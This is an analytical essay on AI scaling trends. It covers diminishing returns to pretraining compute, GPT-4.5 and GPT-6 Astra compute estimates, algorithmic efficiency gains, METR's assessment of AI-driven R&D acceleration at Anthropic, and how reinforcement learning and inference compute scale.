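On four of the six benchmarks, the curve of score against compute hardly moved from one generation of models to the next. In mathematics, later models scored above the earlier curve at the same compute. More pretraining compute is therefore only one way to raise scores, and better post-training has helped a great deal on some tasks.

### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that AI's rapid progress has hidden how inefficient scaling is, and calls this the scaling paradox. Charts of loss against compute usually have logarithmic axes, on which the results form a straight line that looks reassuring but can still mean steeply diminishing returns. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, by Tremlett and Ord (2026), Ord points out that in the best-known early scaling law, halving the loss takes about 20 doublings of compute, or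 a million-fold increase. Charts of accuracy often use a logarithmic axis only for compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires a larger increase in compute than the last.

The million-fold figure comes from a formula without a loss floor. The Chinchilla formula includes one, and halving the *reducible* loss, the part above the floor, takes about 49 times as much compute under the 2024 fit and 88 times under the 2022 fit. No amount of compute could halve the total loss, because the floor makes up most of it.

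Ord's main point holds with either formula. Under the 2024 fit, the first tenfold increase in compute above 5e26 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.016, the second by 0.011 and the third by 0.007. Each step takes ten times as many operations as the last but lowers the loss by about a third less, so an average operation in the second step lowers it only about a fifteenth as much as one in the first.

One reply is that a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. The length it can complete half the time is therefore:

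**H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)**

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Raising accuracy to 99.9%, less than one percentage point higher, extends that to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) therefore argues that gains on short tests can appear to shrink while the length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially.

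The formula is mathematically sound, but the gain in task length depends on how fast errors fall with compute. When errors are rare, the length of task a model can finish is inversely proportional to its error rate. If the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, 400 times the compute would make that length only about three times as great. A much larger gain would require errors on useful tasks to fall considerably faster than the reducible loss. The formula also leaves out a model's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, which would lengthen the tasks it can finish.

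Another reply is that cost grows more slowly than the number of operations. At Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and cost, ten times as much compute costs about six times as much, and the 400-fold increase would cost about 100 times as much. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it, because the cost still rises far faster than the loss falls.

The gains may also be worth more than the fall in loss suggests. In the discussion with Ord, a commenter, Ben West, cited OpenAI's argument that its revenue has grown as quickly as its compute, with both roughly tripling each year. Ord thought it more likely that rising revenue had paid for the extra compute than that the compute had caused the extra revenue. He would not have expected ten times the revenue if OpenAI had bought ten times as much compute in one of those years. Revenue and compute would rise together under either explanation,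 so the figures can't show which is right.

Ord expects the boost that compute gives to AI progress to become perhaps half as important as it has been since 2020. He does not predict that scaling will stop, and he is neutral on whether the formal scaling laws will keep holding. In February 2026 he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward, but allowed that a new way of using compute could prevent it.

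### GPT-4.5 as a test case

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet and a step forward in pretraining. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), ends with the claim that "[w]ith every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". Many people were disappointed, and Kahn (2025) reported on launch day, in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, that the model already lagged behind competitors.

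The model did beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model at the time, but it trailed the small reasoning model o3-mini in science, mathematics and coding:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

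GPT-4.5 was also expensive. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, listed its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the prices of GPT-4o. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, took the launch as evidence that pure scaling had hit a wall or reached massively diminishing returns. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4.5* was less negative. It described the model as a sign that scaling would continue, but said that pretraining alone would no longer bring breakthroughs as large as earlier ones.

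Another reading is that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was too small to judge. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4.5 used about three times the compute of GPT-4, which would cut the reducible loss by 18% under the 2024 fit. Compute grew nearly 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would have cut the reducible loss by about half under the same fit. On this reading, people expected a jump like the previous one, but the increase in compute covered only an eighth of the distance from GPT-4 to 2e29 FLOP on a logarithmic scale.

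People may also have compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow argues that two years of improved models had made the benefit of extra pretraining hard to see. Models a fraction of GPT-4's size could already match or beat it, and reinforcement learning had greatly improved reasoning models. To isolate the effect of pretraining, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend.

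This test is weaker than it looks, partly because tmychow assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, which is above the range that Epoch AI's method allows. A lower figure would make GPT-4.5's scores look even better against the trend, but Epoch AI inferred its figure from benchmark scores, so using it here would be circular. Better post-training could also have raised the scores. Without a reliable compute figure from OpenAI, nobody outside the company can calculate how much the extra compute improved the scores.

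The gains over GPT-4o suggest that returns had not stopped, and the largest improvement in percentage points was in mathematics. But the comparison with o3-mini shows that pretraining was a poor use of additional spending in early 2025. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, drew that conclusion at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). He thought that reasoning still offered easier gains, and that pretraining would become competitive again once those gains had slowed to the same logarithmic pace.

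## How much of the distance can better methods cover?

Better training methods let a developer reach the same result with less compute. In 2024, researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given result was falling by a factor of about three each year. If that rate still holds, better methods account for about 40% of each year's progress toward the endpoint, and larger training runs account for the rest. Later work suggests the gains are much bigger for large runs than for small ones. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before, though training compute has not grown faster. Researchers disagree about how well methods would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

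### How researchers measure an efficiency gain

Effective compute combines the size of a training run and the quality of its methods in one number:

**Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained since a reference year**

Suppose the efficiency of training methods has tripled every year since 2023. A 2026 model trained with 1e26 FLOP then has an effective compute of 27 (3³) times that, or 2.7e27 FLOP, which is how much actual compute a developer still using 2023 methods would need to match it. Such gains help explain how Anthropic could stay at the frontier in 2026 with models that mostly took less than 1e26 FLOP to train.

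Some forecasters define AI progress as growth in effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked participants about a threefold acceleration of progress, defined as faster growth in effective compute, but some seem to have understood the term differently.

To measure a gain, researchers choose a target, such as a loss or a test score. They find how much compute an old method and a new one each need to reach it, then divide the old method's compute by the new one's. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image classification. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential early network, fell by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

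This comparison works only for targets that the old method can reach. If only new models have an ability, the old method might need an astronomical amount of compute to produce it, and the ratio means little. For this reason, according to the 2020 paper, the factor of 44 may greatly understate the progress in image classification over those years.

Retraining old and new language models at full size would cost too much, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and token is worth more every year. It found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold gain a year (1.8 to 5.3). *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similarly wide range of 2 to 6.

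Estimates like this credit better methods with any gain that growth in compute cannot explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth left over after counting workers and machines. The leftover gain in AI includes the effects of better training data as well as better algorithms. It can also include the effects of compute that a developer spent elsewhere, such as on R1, the model whose reasoning examples DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Some of the threefold gain may therefore come from data, and developers may struggle to repeat that part once they have used the best text.

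### A nearer target and a longer reach

Better methods shorten the remaining distance to any fixed level of ability, but they also lengthen the distance that scaling can cover by raising the level that a training run of a given size can reach.

The endpoint run of 2e29 FLOP would use 2.6 orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers could train a model that large in 3.7 years. With better methods, they could match the ability that the endpoint run would produce using Grok 4's methods sooner and with less compute. If efficiency grows threefold a year alongside compute, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and developers would reach that ability in 2.2 years (2.6 ÷ 1.18). They would use about 1.7e28 FLOP, less than a tenth of the endpoint run's compute.

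Now suppose that a developer carries out the full run of 2e29 FLOP after four years of such gains. Methods are then 81 times as efficient (3⁴), which adds 1.9 orders of magnitude:

**Effective distance = raw distance + years × log₁₀(yearly efficiency gain)**

The 2030 run would use 2.6 orders of magnitude more raw compute than Grok 4, but 4.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Someone who counts only raw compute would overestimate how long it will take to reach a given level of ability and underestimate the 2030 run's advance over Grok 4.

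| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to a fixed ability 2.6 orders away | Effective distance to a run of 2e29 FLOP after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 2.6 orders |
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 3.8 orders |
| 3-fold | 2.2 | 4.5 orders |
| 6-fold | 1.8 | 5.7 orders |

Uncertainty about efficiency hardly affects the date of the fixed ability, which moves by less than a year between the 2-fold and 6-fold rows. It affects the effective distance far more, which differs between the same rows by 1.9 orders of magnitude, or nearly three quarters of the raw distance from Grok 4 to the endpoint.

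### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table treats compute and efficiency as independent, so a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at any scale. The 2024 study made the same assumption. It tested a version in which the exponents of the scaling law changed over time, which would make a method's advantage grow or shrink with scale, but found the effect negligible and left it out of the main estimate.

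Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different conclusion by testing individual innovations. The 2024 estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The innovations the team switched off in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and by extrapolating it to large runs, the team could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

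A small difference in exponents can produce this pattern. Suppose two methods perform equally well at 1e16 FLOP, but the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.15) with the old method and as C^(−0.18) with the new one. At 1e21 FLOP, the old method needs 10 times as much compute to match the new one. At 1e26 FLOP, it needs 100 times as much. A developer who scaled the new method from 1e21 to 1e26 FLOP would therefore record a further tenfold gain in efficiency over the old one without changing the method.

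If this is right, part of the yearly efficiency gain is a by-product of larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have made frontier companies tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models have gained at a pace closer to that of hardware improvement. The measured rate also depends on which old method is the baseline. A yearly factor of three may be a fair average for the largest models of the past decade but wrong for a small model, or for a period in which the largest runs stop growing.

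In published results, newer models are usually also larger, so the 2024 method cannot easily separate the effect of date from the effect of scale. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two cleanly by running experiments, but they could train only small models and had to extrapolate to the sizes where most of the gain appears.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the experiments conclusive and describes an extreme case. The usual model multiplies algorithm quality, A, by training compute, T, to get capability. In the extreme model, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If both start at 1 and A rises to 10, the usual model gives a tenfold improvement, but the extreme model gives none. Once T also reaches 10, capability is 100 in both models. If the extreme model is right, a sudden improvement in algorithms would add little capability until developers had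 built the clusters to use it.

The same paper offers another possible reading of the experiments. Researchers may have invented methods that favor large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, and about 15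 interviews. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, using the company's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

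The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

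Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models made that explanation harder to defend.

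METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates were still rising, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

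### What caused the acceleration?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This finding concerns only what changed after October 2025, so compute could still have contributed its usual share of progress.

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled with AI's help, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though staff described early signs of such work.

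*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants because they were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic's later acceleration could therefore be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's.

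This explanation fits both the timing and a lasting change of pace, because OpenAI's faster rate persisted. It fits less well with METR's view that AI's share of the acceleration grew during 2026. But METR could not publish its reasons for that view, so outsiders cannot test the two explanations against each other. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be evidence for AI assistance, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models.

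Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would show how much improved methods contributed. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

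In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had already noted that, across the industry, evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

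METR also disclosed two problems with the process. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar to METR's. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because both organizations relied on Anthropic's data.

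The factor of 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

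### How much does research depend on compute?

Besides training models, developers use large numbers of chips to test ideas for better methods. If those experiments are essential to improving methods, a shortage of chips would slow both that improvement and the growth of training runs.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, examined what a doubling of overall progress would require. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, methods have to improve by more than twice the old rate if training compute keeps growing as before. If compute supplied a share s of earlier progress, the required speedup is:

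**Speedup in methods = (2 − s) ÷ (1 − s)**

If compute supplies one third of progress, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it supplies half, 3 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. At the rates in the table above, compute would supply about 60% of progress, and methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast. Efficiency would then have to grow about 45-fold a year instead of 3-fold. That seems very fast, and it may mean that compute supplied much less than 60% of Anthropic's earlier progress, or that points on the index don't correspond closely to effective compute.

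Cotra then assumes that research labor and experiment compute matter equally:

**Pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)**

With the same chips, a company would need four times as much research labor to double the pace at which methods improve, and nine times as much to triple it. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra ultimately guesses that a twofold to threefold speedup requires AI to be making researchers about 10 times as productive.

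Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But they answered by emoji vote in informal Slack polls, and Brinsa notes that METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa started from a more concrete figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as before AI. He concluded only that coding agents by themselves plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

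If Cotra's formula is roughly right, extra labor can make up for scarce chips, but with diminishing returns. With a fixed supply of experiment compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labor. AI could supply that much labor if it came to do most of the research itself, but the chips it ran on would no longer be available for experiments.

Gundlach's results suggest that labor may be a poorer substitute for compute than the formula implies. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers may not recognize it until they have used a great deal of compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. The transformer is their main example, and if future advances resemble it, researchers could run thousands of small experiments and still miss them.

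Forethought's 2025 study *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate. It, too, treats compute as an obstacle, because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can do more of both. According to the study, these limits will probably slow progress, but an accelerating cycle is still possible.

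The evidence from Anthropic gives some support to this more optimistic view. Brinsa describes an interview in which a researcher said that coding a single idea could once take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now test far more. A shortage of staff time held back at least those experiments. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

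Those findings also come from a company with so many chips that it could keep its training runs fairly small and have a great deal of compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but its published conclusions do not separate the effects of AI assistance and any growth in experiment compute.

The contribution of better methods matters most if training compute slows to the 1.4-fold yearly growth that cheaper chips alone would allow. Compute would then take 18 years to grow by the 2.6 orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4. If methods kept improving threefold a year despite the slowdown, developers would need only about four years to reach the ability that this much compute would give with today's methods. If the improvement in methods slowed in proportion to compute, to about 1.26-fold a year, they would need almost 11. No leading developer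 has yet had to work with a fixed supply of chips, so we cannot tell from the record which estimate is closer.

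## Where do reinforcement learning and inference belong on the scale?

Reinforcement learning (RL) and inference each need their own scale, because an extra FLOP of either doesn't improve a model's ability by the same amount as an extra FLOP of pretraining. Until 2024 this hardly mattered, since pretraining made up about 99% of most language models' training compute. Since then, developers have multiplied their RL compute, and models write far longer answers. Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as using three times as much inference compute. By a rougher comparison, the same improvement would take a little over twice as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI considers the evidence for this estimate thin, and the RL studies published in 2026 used models much smaller than the leading ones.

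### Why one total used to be enough

When pretraining took 100 times as much compute as post-training, tripling post-training compute raised the total by only 2%. Training compute was also a fair guide to the cost of each answer, because models that took more compute to train were generally larger and cost more per token, and answers were short.

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning (RL) to work through problems at length, and users can often choose how long the models reason. Two models with the same total training compute can therefore have had very different amounts of RL, and a single model's scores can vary widely with the number of tokens it writes.

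RL initially used little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for its early reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the amount used for pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which covers a family of models from start to finish, reports about 1.4 million chip-hours of RL, or 17% of all compute excluding offline data generation.

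RL compute can grow a lot without moving a model far on a scale of total training compute. In this table, each row has the same pretraining compute and ten times the RL compute of the row before.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total (pretraining = 1) | Growth of the total since the row above | In orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold | 0.04 |
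| 100% | 2 | 1.8-fold | 0.26 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold | 0.74 |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2-fold | 0.96 |

Going from 1% to 100% raises RL compute a hundredfold but only doubles the total, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI attributes this to how cheaply post-training could improve a model in 2025. In its illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With new reasoning techniques, the developer gets the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, which cuts the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

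Post-training was also cheap to expand. Epoch AI thinks tripling it was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In the original $202 million example, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pretraining.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or an even larger model. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training data. Developers have to test new RL methods repeatedly, and each test takes more compute on a larger model. They also need many good practice problems for the model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this influenced the decision.

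Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that reinforcement learning (RL) would soon stop being a small part of training compute. It cited an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months, and thought that such growth could not last much more than a year. Once RL made up a large part of the total, tripling it would cost nearly as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

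That expectation was almost certainly right. The central estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9e26 FLOP, is 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. Even if GPT-6 Astra took only a third of that and GPT-4.5 was at the top of its estimated range, GPT-6 Astra still used twice as much compute. On the central estimates, OpenAI has also returned to the old pace of fivefold annual growth, which would have given about an 11-fold increase over the 18 months between the two releases. GPT-6 Astra is still well below the trend that began with GPT-4.

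OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided GPT-6 Astra's compute between pretraining and RL, so outsiders can't tell which grew. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive expects the next model to use 400,000 GPUs, though without giving a date. With the same kind of chip, utilization and training time as Astra, that would supply about 3.6e27 FLOP.

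### Ord's case that cheap RL gains will end

Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that further gains from RL would soon become too expensive. The argument begins with two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. The score rose from about 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% over a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

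The RL line is roughly half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude to bring the same gain:

**Equivalent increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)²**

Matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, and matching the gain from a threefold increase would take about a tenfold increase. The 10,000 is rounded, and the exact scores imply that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute.

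Ord checked the slope against a chart from the launch of o3, on which a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the AIME score from 26% to 88%. That implies a 7,400-fold increase for a 60-point gain. A direct comparison of the two models also fits the formula, since OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two benchmarks. Ord takes this as a sign of another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has published no RL figure for GPT-5, so this comparison cannot confirm the formula.

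To compare pretraining with RL, Ord uses two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Squaring 1,000 gives the equivalent increase in RL compute, a factor of one million. Each early GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, so matching one such step with RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

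These poor returns mattered little while RL was small. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining increased training costs by only a tenth, which was worthwhile if it let the model reach the same scores with a third of the tokens. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL raises training costs 5.5-fold. A chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached that level of RL. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November 2025 version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

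If Ord's conversion is right, the same total training compute can represent very different gains in capability, depending on how it is divided between pretraining and RL. Suppose Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP were half pretraining and half RL, and a developer then trained a model with 2e29 FLOP. Putting nearly all of that into pretraining would raise pretraining compute 800-fold, or by 2.9 orders of magnitude. Putting nearly all of it into RL would raise RL compute by the same factor, but the gain would match only about one order of magnitude of pretraining.

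Ord concludes that most future gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer answers, which cost more at every use. An earlier essay, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, found that longer answers already accounted for most of the gains. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older model it was probably built on. On a practice version of AIME, RL added 4 percentage points at the same answer length, and longer answers added another 45. On another benchmark, longer answers supplied 63% of the gain.

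### The replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this. If a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, that often seems more efficient than more RL. Epoch AI also accepts that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use long outputs well. It objects to the 10,000-fold figure because the figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November version answers part of this objection by reproducing a labeled OpenAI chart that confirms the 100-fold range. The data are still limited, because both RL curves come from one company and one mathematics competition.

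RL methods have probably improved as well. Epoch AI points to ScaleRL, a method from Khatri and colleagues. Its scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as those of GRPO, a common older method. If leading developers had doubled the slope of OpenAI's curves, RL would be about as effective as inference, and matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000. The ScaleRL tests used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that the slope can change. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the cost.

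Epoch AI also argues that the price of a given ability falls quickly, very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them. The falling price also doesn't help people who always need the newest abilities.

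Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that higher spending on inference can be sustainable. Suppose an AI model costs $10 to run on a job that a person would do for $100, and its successor costs $100 to run on a job that a person would do for $1,000. The cost per job has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as a person. Developers can repeat that kind of progress without AI losing its cost advantage. If the successor instead cost $50 to run on a $100 job that the older model couldn't do, AI would have lost part of that advantage, and developers could not repeat such a gain many times.

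Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the essay's graphs use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so this conclusion is an informed judgment. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog suggests testing it by comparing how fast the cost of the AI's work doubles with how fast the length of the tasks doubles. If costs doubled faster, AI would be losing its price advantage.

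### What newer experiments found

Khatri and colleagues found that RL follows an S-shaped curve:

**Score gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

C is RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is. The middle of the curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, and Ord thinks the o1 results lie there. Near the ceiling, another tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing.

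The ceiling depends on the method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000, which is only double the compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that predictions were reliable to about twice the compute in mathematics, and noisier in coding and planning.

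To study how pretraining and RL interact, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on records of chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Until scores neared their limit, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised a model's score by a fixed amount. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models pretrained on more data gained more from each tenfold increase. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

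These results suggest that pretraining and RL each make the other more valuable, whereas Ord's comparison treats them as alternatives. When Shen and colleagues used their formula to find the best split, RL's share rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The largest budget in that calculation was only 1e21 FLOP, but if larger models follow the same pattern, a developer who expands RL will also have reason to expand pretraining.

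The best evidence that RL scales predictably over larger increases in compute comes from video games. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs on two games and gave them Elo ratings, as chess players are given. Each tenfold increase in compute added 220 to 240 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the previous program about four times in five. The trend predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. However, the best model size did not grow steadily in one of the games, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

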